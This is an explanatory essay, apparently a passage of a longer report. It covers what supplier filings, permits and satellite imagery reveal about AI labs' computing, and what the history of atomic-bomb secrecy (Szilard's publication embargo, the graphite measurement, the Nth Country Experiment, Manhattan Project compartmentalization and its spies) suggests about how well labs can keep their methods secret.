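A lab's suppliers report to their own investors, and those filings can reveal what the lab spends. Before Anthropic filed publicly, *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) noted that much of Anthropic's computing bill was already visible in the filings of the companies that sold it capacity. After the November amendment, *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for the year and found 18 business relationships. Both sides named each other in only four of them, only Anthropic named the partner in eight, only the partner named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two.

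Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the partners that disclosed a relationship with Anthropic when Anthropic did not. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai over seven years, but its prospectus doesn't mention the company. The yearly payments equal 39% of Akamai's revenue, so Akamai could hardly treat the contract as immaterial. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a much larger contract, but it equals only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet refers to Anthropic as "a private company".

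The relative size of a contract doesn't fully explain whether a supplier names the customer. Amazon named Anthropic even though the contract was worth only 1.5% of its revenue, while SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus but called it "Customer B" in a later quarterly report. Anyone who had read both SpaceX documents would have recognised the customer. Still, a lab's order is generally easiest to see in the accounts of a company that depends on it. The pattern resembles Alchian's, in which lithium was the main business of the Lithium Corporation but only one of many products for American Potash & Chemical.

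### Scale and timing, but not method

Chip purchases, data centres and financial filings reveal little about how a lab trains its models. Forlini reports that Anthropic described a "proprietary orchestration layer" that took years to build and decides which work to run on which chips. A rival now knows that the software exists and that Anthropic considers it valuable, but would still have to write its own.

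A good estimate of training compute, like a good estimate of a model's size, could help a rival judge whether a lab has found a better method. But the compute estimates are too rough to reveal small advances. *The Price of Progress* estimated that better algorithms cut the price of running models roughly threefold each year. If training improved at the same rate, a twofold error in estimated compute would hide about seven and a half months of progress. The comparison is loose because training and running a model are different jobs.

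Renting makes it harder to tell which lab uses a data centre. The company named on the permit may lease the site to one lab or split it among several customers. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes can't tell who uses a data centre, or how much of it, even when its physical analysis is sound. Counting only the sites that carry a lab's name could therefore badly underestimate its capacity, while attributing all of a shared site to one lab would overestimate it.

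Governments could use the same evidence to check whether other countries are complying with an agreement to limit AI, though shared buildings would cause the same trouble. The approach also works for at least some sites abroad. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* added a report on Huawei's Horinger site in China. But permits are harder to get in many countries, so analysts there rely more on overhead images.

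### Can a lab hide what it buys?

The easiest precaution is to stop contractors from publicising details of a lab's data centres. Crusoe, which developed the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in an annual report on the company's social and environmental impact. A lab could restrict such publicity in its contracts. That would remove some precise figures, but analysts would still have permits and satellite images.

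A contract is less conspicuous in the accounts of a very large supplier, but the largest suppliers also compete with the labs, and they learn about any order placed with them. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, and might put their own needs first when chips are scarce. Smaller suppliers may be less of a competitive threat, but they are more likely to have to disclose the deal.

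A lab can also choose buildings that reveal less. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips, and Epoch AI's model doesn't work on it. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Smaller sites, below about 100 megawatts, are more likely to escape notice. But splitting a training run among them requires fast links between distant buildings, and the lab needs power, permits and staff at each one.

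A lab could hide how much capacity it needs by deliberately building more, since outsiders couldn't tell the useful capacity from the spare. Epoch AI estimates that capacity costs $38 billion a gigawatt, so this would be extremely expensive unless the lab could rent out the surplus.

A lab can avoid most financial disclosure by staying private, although its suppliers may still name it. If Anthropic had stayed private, it would have had to do without the $81.3 billion it raised in November or find private investors willing to provide it. Those investors would also have wanted to see the accounts, but Anthropic could have asked them to keep them confidential.

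## Did withholding publications protect the atomic bomb?

A lab can do little to hide a building full of chips, but it can withhold its results. Physicists tried withholding results on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, before any government required it.

In fission, a neutron (an uncharged particle found in most atoms) strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom and splits it, releasing energy and two or three neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn. This chain reaction can run steadily in a reactor or, under other conditions, grow fast enough to explode.

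### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

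News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who he rightly suspected was working on the same problem. He said he might later cable Joliot to ask him to withhold his results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to tell Joliot that he was studying fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

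The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, but Szilard persuaded Fermi to have the *Physical Review* delay publishing their papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the plan.

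Joliot refused, partly because he believed in open science. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan, and if anyone broke it, his team would lose the credit and perhaps the money for its research on nuclear power. He also doubted that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany. The French thought the secret was already out, because a news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the French discovery in February.

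On 22 April *Nature* printed the French group's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. This number matters because a chain reaction can continue only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more:

neutrons per fission × share of them that cause another fission ≥ 1

The French estimated that each fission releases 3.5 neutrons, in which case 29% of the neutrons would have to split another nucleus to sustain a chain reaction. Columbia's estimate of two neutrons would raise that share to half. The true number is about 2.5, which requires 40%, so the French estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it is.

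The paper had an immediate effect. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that German scientists met to set up a "Uranium Club" on 29 April, a week after the paper appeared.

Weart thinks Szilard came "within an inch of success". That may be generous, since fission had been discovered in Berlin. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) also found, in *Nuclear Fission*, that the prospect of a bomb was "common knowledge" in 1939. Szilard's plan would mainly have hidden a number that German physicists could eventually have measured. But only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this kind of experiment, so the delay might have been useful. Publishing the number also prompted official research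 in Britain, which later decided to build a bomb, while Germany did not. It is therefore hard to say whether publication did the Allies more harm than good.

### The journal controls of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept printing papers on it. Szilard withheld a paper he completed in February 1940, which concluded that there was a strong chance of making a reactor work. He also suggested a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications before they had made a name for themselves. The US government's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy, though an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

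In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that would undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not seen any connection with the fission problem. Anyone who had thought of Turner's idea independently could now read that the first step, making neptunium, worked.

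Authors can't recognise a sensitive result if they don't know what the secret is. So when a small group keeps a secret well, this kind of accident becomes more likely.

The letter drew protests from as far away as Britain, which helped a plan that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just started. Breit had recently joined the National Research Council and used his position there to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. His committee released the harmless papers and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. He told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals published about fission, without government help.

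Breit's plan gave authors' priority much the same protection as Szilard's, but Breit had an official position and better timing, since German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit also had only a few editors to persuade, because nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*.

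### The graphite measurement

The best evidence that withholding results worked concerns a measurement that Fermi and Herbert Anderson made in the spring of 1940. They found that carbon, which is available in bulk as graphite, absorbs hardly any neutrons. This mattered because the reactors physicists were then considering needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium. A moderator must absorb very few neutrons, or the chain reaction stops.

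Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept the result secret. Later that year German physicists measured carbon's absorption themselves and wrongly concluded that it was too high. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart argues that the American figure could have led the Germans to a different approach, and that publishing it "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

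The secrecy didn't cause the German mistake, but it kept the Germans from discovering it. This was an unusually good secret to keep because it was a single number that determined which of two expensive approaches a rival should choose, and it was so hard to measure that a rival might get it wrong. The secrecy also misled friends. French physicists who had escaped to England favoured heavy water, and the British followed them and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

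Historians have other explanations for Germany's failure. *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) describes a divided scientific community and a project of about 1,000 people. Its best-known physicist, Werner Heisenberg, was still unclear in 1945 about how much material a bomb would need. Some historians think he knew the answer and hid it, others that he got it wrong, and others that he never tried very hard to work it out. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked him in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious.

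With the graphite figure, Germany might well have had a working reactor sooner. But a bomb would also have required an industrial effort that the German government never ordered. Keeping the figure secret therefore probably did more to prevent a German reactor than a German bomb.

### Flerov's letter to Stalin

The best evidence against withholding results comes from the Soviet Union. Georgy Flerov was a young physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck. While serving as an air force lieutenant during the war, he tried to keep up with foreign research on uranium. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on the subject had disappeared from foreign journals and concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb. He wrote to scientists and officials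 in 1941 and 1942, and to Stalin in April 1942.

Flerov was right, but the missing papers had other possible explanations. The Soviet Union had suspended its own nuclear research in 1941 because most of its physicists were doing other war work, and American physicists might have stopped for a similar reason. But the United States stayed out of the war until December 1941, so the earlier the papers had stopped, the less likely it was that ordinary war work was the reason. Ptak quotes another version of the story, in which the important clue was that no American responded to the discovery Flerov had helped to make. Ptak points out that Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler also gave Americans a reason not to respond.

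Soviet spies had already reported the secret. In the summer of 1941 a British government committee concluded that a bomb was possible and could be ready in a few years. Holloway says that an agent in London got the committee's report to Moscow that October, six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. The Soviet government did nothing with it. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap.

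Stalin ordered a small research project on 28 September 1942, after more intelligence arrived, including some about German work. Its new leader, Igor Kurchatov, read the British report that autumn and told his superiors that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

Historians differ over how much spies and Soviet scientists each contributed to the Kremlin's interest in the bomb. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg attribute that interest to the spies. An archive's note to a letter from Kurchatov to Beria attributes it to both intelligence reports and pressure from Soviet scientists. According to The New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself.

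Flerov's letter shows that a competent outsider can detect a secret programme from the papers it doesn't publish. The missing papers gave him no information about how to build a bomb, which came from spies instead. His inference could still have been valuable as independent support for reports that Beria distrusted, but it isn't clear that anyone in Moscow used it that way.

The silence also began too late to hide the basic science from Soviet physicists. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* proposed military work on atomic energy, citing recent papers that had mostly appeared abroad. In Britain, Rudolf Peierls had published a paper on how to calculate the amount of uranium a chain reaction needs, though he had wondered whether he should. He and Otto Frisch then used the method to show the British government that a bomb was practical, and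 according to Holloway, two Soviet physicists used the same paper to reach a similar conclusion.

A steady supply of unimportant fission papers might have hidden the gap from Flerov. Breit's committee did release the papers it judged harmless, but evidently there were too few. To produce more, physicists would have had to keep doing and writing up minor work while the bomb project needed them.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

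The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed every government that an atomic bomb worked. In May, Beria and Kurchatov had asked Stalin for an expansion of the Soviet project that included only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his top priority, and Holloway cites official figures showing that more than 600,000 people were involved by 1951. Stalin had known about the American project for years, so the bombing mainly increased how much he was willing to spend, though it also gave him a more urgent reason to want a bomb.

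Six days after Hiroshima, the US government released an official account of the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme. The project's leaders had commissioned it from the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth in April 1944. They expected to have to release some details after the bomb was used, mainly to credit people who had worked in secret. Smyth and his superiors agreed to include a fact if it met at least one of three tests: readers needed it to understand the project, it was already generally known or could be deduced, or it did not matter for making bombs.

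They were trying to withhold the know-how for producing a bomb while releasing the general science. The second test was sensible, because there's little point in hiding what a rival can easily work out. But it required them to guess what outsiders could deduce, and people inside a secret programme tend to be bad at this. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the historian Alex Wellerstein said that few of them have experience looking for what is already public. Even a clear rule is hard to apply consistently. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same government secrecy guide, redacted by different censors, and could sometimes recover the whole text by combining them.

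According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, wanted the government to focus more on controlling nuclear materials than on controlling written knowledge. Congress took a different approach in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category of secret called "restricted data". This category could cover information about nuclear weapons even if a private citizen had worked it out from public sources.

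### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing how much this knowledge was worth. It asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public literature. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, the "Nth country" being whichever state might be next to build a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records.

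The physicists could use the laboratory's computers for calculations but had to avoid all classified information. The committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track. The laboratory expected the work to take one year. The physicists took nearly three years, and about three person-years of effort, to finish a design that they considered credible without a test. After their final briefing at Livermore, they learned that it would probably have worked, with an explosion about as large as Hiroshima's. Nobody built it, so this conclusion rests on the judgement of weapons designers.

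The three knew that a bomb was possible, an important advantage over the wartime scientists. They also had twenty years of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. But James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited their report, put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about design could no longer stop a capable state, but such a state would still need plutonium. A contributor to the report estimated that a reactor and processing plants to make it would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The three physicists had none of this. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because making a weapon takes skills that people acquire through practice, which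 scholars call tacit knowledge.

The government still withholds the list of public sources that the physicists used. A new team with that list would know which sources to read.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, commissioned Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland was a freelance journalist who had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. For six months he read encyclopedia articles, toured weapons plants and interviewed staff, usually telling them why he was there. He then wrote a description of the idea behind the hydrogen bomb, and the editors sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy.

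The department replied that the article contained restricted data, and sued to stop publication. To win, it had to persuade a judge that the article was both accurate and new. Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, agreed and granted a temporary ban. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs, that none correctly described the American type, and that Morland's account was more accurate than any before it. Both this finding and the judge's summary of a sworn statement by the physicist Hans Bethe were public. Bethe said that Morland's manuscript described the essential design and operation of such weapons.

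In April 1979 scientists at Argonne, another government laboratory, complained to a senator that officials had confirmed something that nobody could have deduced from unclassified information. The department classified their letter, but a California student newspaper printed it. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter from Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, that set out his own design. The government then dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November. Readers could be far more confident in the article than if the government had ignored it.

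The case is weaker evidence than it first appears of what public information alone can reveal. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that officials suspected sympathetic laboratory scientists of helping the writers, who insisted that they had used public information. Morland's interviews could have given him a lot of guidance even if nobody meant to reveal anything. For years, an MIT professor had challenged graduate students to design a workable hydrogen bomb from what they could find, and none had succeeded.

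Warren didn't think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that would take a large industry and skilled scientists. But he worried that the article would provide "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys" and let a medium-sized country finish sooner. As an example, he cited the French physicists of the late 1930s, whose equation left out part of the chain reaction, an error nobody noticed for about a year.

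### What carries over to AI

AI labs face the same problem Szilard had with Joliot. A lab that withholds a result gains little if a competitor publishes the same thing a month later, and the competitor gets the credit, the recruits and possibly the investment. Breit could solve the problem because nearly everyone recognised the emergency and a few editors controlled what got printed. AI labs can publish on their own websites, so no journal has the control over their work that the *Physical Review* had over physicists' papers.

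The graphite case suggests that a lab should be especially careful with results that show which of several plausible approaches works, even when they look too minor to be secret. A rival that has wrongly given up on a method may never return to it unless someone publishes a reason to. The neptunium letter shows why a lab's reviewers need to know what the important secrets are, even if most of its researchers don't.

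Flerov's inference is easier to repeat today because software can track who has stopped publishing on which topics. The *Progressive* case suggests that a lab may confirm a speculative post by demanding its removal or suing over it, much as xAI drew attention to an engineer's ranking of its unreleased model.

Labs also have a harder time than the Manhattan Project did hiding what is possible. The project could conceal that a bomb was possible until it used one, but a lab earns money by selling access to what it has built, so every new product shows rivals what can be done.

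The largest difference between the bomb and frontier AI is in materials. A government that knew how to design a bomb still had to find uranium and build reactors or enrichment plants, and the Soviet Union didn't know in August 1945 where its uranium would come from. Secrecy about design was only one of several obstacles. Advanced chips are scarce and expensive too, but a lab's main rivals already own or rent them in large numbers, so not knowing the lab's methods may be their main obstacle.

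Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so a leaked insight may also weaken the material barrier. Secrecy about methods is therefore more valuable in AI than the history of the bomb would suggest, at least against well-equipped rivals. A group with few chips is more like the three physicists at Livermore, who had a design but lacked the means to build it.

Tacit knowledge probably protects AI labs less than it protected bomb-makers. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that written information is rarely enough to reproduce a technology, but a computer virus is an exception because its code is the finished product. Algorithmic insights fall in between. If an insight is a few lines of code, a competitor may be able to test it the same day, but using a method for keeping a huge training run stable may require engineers who have done it before.

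Wellerstein thinks access to written secrets rarely explains why countries succeeded or failed in building nuclear weapons, and that politics, cost and treaties usually matter more. He accepts that secrecy might give diplomacy more time, though he says this is hard to prove. An AI lab can likewise expect at most a delay from withholding a method that its rivals could find themselves.

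## Did compartmentalization protect the atomic bomb?

By the summer of 1940, American physicists were keeping fission results out of the journals. When the US Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942, it also wanted to keep the secret from most of the project's own workers, who numbered nearly 130,000 at the peak. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". He called this the heart of security, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US government's National Counterintelligence Center.

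The civilian bodies that oversaw uranium research before Groves already required compartmentalization, but they applied it mainly to laboratories. The Army extended it to factories, purchasing and even Congress.

### How the rule worked

The project's regulations allowed employees information only if they needed it for their work, and only as much of it as the work required. Employees worked in small teams where possible, and one team could not inspect or discuss another's work.

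Officials split up the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody who held one part could see the overall purpose. They told manufacturers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. The code name for the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bomb, was "Site Y". Plutonium's code name was "94", a poor disguise because 94 is its atomic number.

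Most workers knew only about the activity at their own site, and they usually didn't know what their building produced. One plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used electromagnets to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb can use, from the common form. Officials gave its staff a plausible but false account of the process and the product.

Written agreements controlled what passed between sites. In June 1943 Groves met Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory developing reactors. They agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only information that helped the work at both. The agreement named the people who could take part and barred exchanges about production reactors, weapons or timetables. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to visit Chicago.

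The Army also censored mail at Los Alamos and tried to hide the fact. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked there, recalled decades later in his lecture *Los Alamos From Below* that the censors told him to ask his wife not to mention censorship in her letters. When he wrote to pass on the request, they sent his letter back because it mentioned censorship.

The project was harder to keep secret from Congress, which had to fund it. By early 1944 Groves's staff expected to need at least $600 million for the next financial year, too much to hide in the Army's ordinary budget. Officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders, who got the money approved while most members did not know what it was for.

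### The exception at Los Alamos

Technicians at Los Alamos learned only what their tasks required, but the scientific staff had much broader access. They could attend technical meetings across divisions, according to *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020), a historical article from the laboratory. Oppenheimer also held a regular colloquium where they discussed problems from the whole laboratory. Groves disliked the arrangement but tolerated it.

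The case for free discussion was that a bomb design depended on explosives, metallurgy and nuclear physics, and people can't help with a problem they have never heard of. Before Los Alamos opened, Feynman toured the groups in Chicago to learn about their work. He says that his suggestion to one group solved in half an hour a problem it had worked on for three months. He may have forgotten the conversations where he had nothing to offer, but even an occasional gain of this size would justify many meetings.

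Groves could tolerate the talk because Los Alamos was on a remote mesa, behind fences, and the Army tried to keep what the scientists knew from getting out. The site was in effect one large compartment, so a single disloyal scientist could learn most of what was known there.

### Who got through

Security officers read mail, listened to telephone calls and worked undercover as hotel clerks and electricians. They identified people who were passing information to Soviet officials from the project's laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. But they caught no spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). Historians now know of four spies there and a fifth, George Koval, at other sites.

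| Spy | Job | What he could learn | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist from the British team | How the plutonium bomb worked, some of every major division's work, and part of the design of a uranium plant | A detailed account of the plutonium bomb, and early work on the hydrogen bomb |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist, aged 19 | Work on the plutonium bomb | A description of the bomb and ways to purify plutonium |
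| David Greenglass | Army machinist | The shapes of the bomb's explosive charges and how to cast them | Information about the charges |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician | The circuit that fired the detonators | Unknown |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety officer at Oak Ridge and Dayton, Ohio | Production processes in the buildings he monitored | Reports on the production of bomb materials, according to Russian accounts |

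The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until a runaway chain reaction starts. Greenglass and Seborer each saw a few of its components. When historians identified Seborer as a spy in 2019, they knew very little about his work. In January 2020 the *New York Times* suggested that he probably knew more than the other three spies at Los Alamos. Carr disagrees, arguing that a technician would have known nothing about producing plutonium and little about the weapon's physics.

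Carr's argument depends partly on the assumption that people followed the rules. The laboratory let staff leave safes open as long as someone with access was watching. Feynman recalls that, early on, staff kept secret papers in wooden cabinets, and anyone could tip a cabinet back and pull the papers out from underneath. In 1956 a laboratory security official judged that someone with limited knowledge of nuclear physics could have deduced the principle of implosion from what was available in one of Seborer's divisions. Compartments probably restricted Seborer to some electronics and the general idea of implosion, still far less than Fuchs had.

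Fuchs is a harder case for defenders of the rule. Before he went to Los Alamos, he had worked on the control system of the gaseous diffusion plant, which separated uranium-235 by pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers. He therefore knew about both production and design, which the Army had tried to keep apart. The colloquium and the cross-division meetings widened his knowledge, but stricter need-to-know rules would not have kept implosion from him, because he needed to know about it to do his job.

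Koval had a junior position but a similar advantage. His job was to check radiation levels, so he had a legitimate reason to enter buildings whose own staff could not visit each other. He was an American who had moved to the Soviet Union and returned as an officer of its military intelligence. The evidence for how much he contributed is weaker than for Fuchs, since much of it comes from Russia, which honoured him after his death.

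The Soviets compartmentalized too, but they made one damaging mistake by having the courier Harry Gold collect material from both Fuchs and Greenglass. Gold told the FBI everything after his arrest. Hall had used a different courier, so Gold could not incriminate him, and Hall was never prosecuted. Separate sources also let Moscow check one account of the bomb against another, which was useful because Beria distrusted the reports.

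All five were spying for an ally, but Wellerstein (2013) notes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that the secrecy was aimed mainly at Germany. In early 1944, the project's leaders reported that they had discovered no espionage by Germany or its allies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the same security service missed the spies at Los Alamos.

### What the stolen information was worth

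In September 1944 Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote to Beria that he had spent the past month studying 3,000 new pages of stolen papers. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) reproduces his letter. Kurchatov had learned from the papers what to do, but he lacked the means to do it. He complained that the Soviet effort was "completely unsatisfactory" and short of raw materials and equipment. His laboratory had about 100 people that year, including support staff.

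Some of the information changed the direction of Soviet research. In a memorandum released in 2025, Kurchatov wrote that intelligence showed the other side had chosen diffusion to separate uranium. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) quotes him as saying this was unexpected, because Soviet scientists had thought diffusion practically unusable and had worked only on centrifuges. Like the graphite measurement Fermi withheld, this was a secret about which of two expensive approaches to try.

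Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues where such ideas came from. He presented the ideas as his own suggestions in meetings and seminars, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. The other physicists then did the research themselves. This protected the spies and tested the information, but it used up some of the time the spying had saved.

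The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Estimates of how much later the test would have been without spies are rough:

- Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute named after Kurchatov, say that intelligence saved about a year. They add that it would have been useless without their physicists' own calculations.
- The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates of about two years for the Western scientists who passed on secrets.
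- Wellerstein thinks the saving is very difficult to quantify, because Soviet scientists redid all the work and had to figure out most of the production of bomb materials themselves.

Historian Mark Kramer told the *New York Times*, in an article reposted by Common Sense & Wonder (2019), that the spies helped Soviet scientists more than the scientists liked to admit, by steering them away from false leads. Scientists have a reason to play down the spies' help, and intelligence services have a reason to exaggerate it. But Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet weapons scientists, had little to gain by crediting Fuchs, and he wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to him.

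The estimates also differ because the value of a stolen design depends on what else is delaying the bomb. Suppose a country needs five years to make enough plutonium and three years to design a weapon, and does both at once. Stolen drawings that cut the design work to one year save no time, because the country still has to wait five years for the plutonium. But a hint that shortens plutonium production by a year brings the bomb forward by a year. Historians who think uranium and factories set the pace of the Soviet program will therefore give Fuchs's knowledge of implosion less credit than those who think scientific mistakes would have caused the longest delays.

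Compartmentalization limited what most of the spies could take, but it made only a modest difference because the best-placed spy knew so much. No one can tell how many other people would have given Moscow something useful if it had been looser.

### What compartments cost

Leo Szilard campaigned for secrecy in 1939 but became one of the harshest critics of secrecy inside the project. He told a congressional committee after the war that, because the relevant facts were in different compartments, scientists had failed to realise they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs. Otherwise, he said, "We could have had it eighteen months earlier."

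That would have meant a bomb in about January 1944, well before Germany surrendered. But this is the hindsight judgement of one man, a committed opponent of the policy, and it assumes that the huge plants would have been built that much sooner. The missed connection also seems to date from before Groves took over, in which case the earlier civilian rules were to blame. Szilard said on another occasion that important matters gradually leaked through the compartments anyway, which suggests that the compartments delayed ideas more than they stopped them.

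Edward Condon's complaint is better documented because he made it at the time. Condon, a prominent physicist from the electrical company Westinghouse, resigned from Los Alamos on 26 April 1943, after about a month. According to *Here's your damned organization chart*, an article on the laboratory's history, he thought the security rules would prevent effective contact with the project's other sites. He told Oppenheimer that working under them was like doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Free discussion inside Los Alamos didn't solve this, since the laboratory still needed results from Chicago and Oak Ridge. Oppenheimer was also dissatisfied with the channels to other sites in the weeks after the June agreement.

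In the most alarming story, told by Feynman, the Los Alamos physicist Emilio Segrè went to Oak Ridge to help measure the purity of its uranium. He saw workers moving a tank of uranium solution and realised that they planned to handle purified uranium in the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and didn't expect the plant ever to hold that much. But water slows neutrons, as graphite does, so a much smaller amount in solution could start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation.

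Feynman inspected the plant and found more dangers, including boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. The people who stored them had no way of knowing this was dangerous. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that they couldn't follow the rules reliably unless they understood them, and the colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The engineers then did their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

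The physics is sound, but this account, including Feynman's belief that the plant would otherwise have blown up, rests on his recollection. It also shows that safety work is awkward for a compartmentalized organisation, because someone has to know about every building. Koval was one of the people at Oak Ridge with that sort of access.

Feynman also described the young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. At first nobody told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission from security, Feynman explained the bomb to them. They began to work at night and invent better methods, and finished nine problems in three months.

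This would be a ninefold increase in speed, but Feynman also quotes a colleague who put the later rate at nearly two problems a month, which would make the increase less than sixfold. Feynman had just replaced a manager who, by his account, had stopped supervising anyone, and the group had learned to run several problems at once. Knowing the purpose probably helped a good deal, but these other changes must account for part of the improvement.

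Groves, however, believed that compartments made people more efficient by making them "stick to their knitting". He may have been right about routine work with clear instructions. James Franck, a physicist on the project, accepted in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be strict, but said that it had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Nobody ran a comparable project without compartments, so the amount of talent and time lost to them is unknown.

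### What outsiders could still see

Compartments keep insiders from combining facts, but they don't stop outsiders. Groves understood this. He says in his memoirs that he wanted nothing in print that might draw attention to any part of the project, even if it revealed nothing vital (extract published by Isegoria in *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, 2025).

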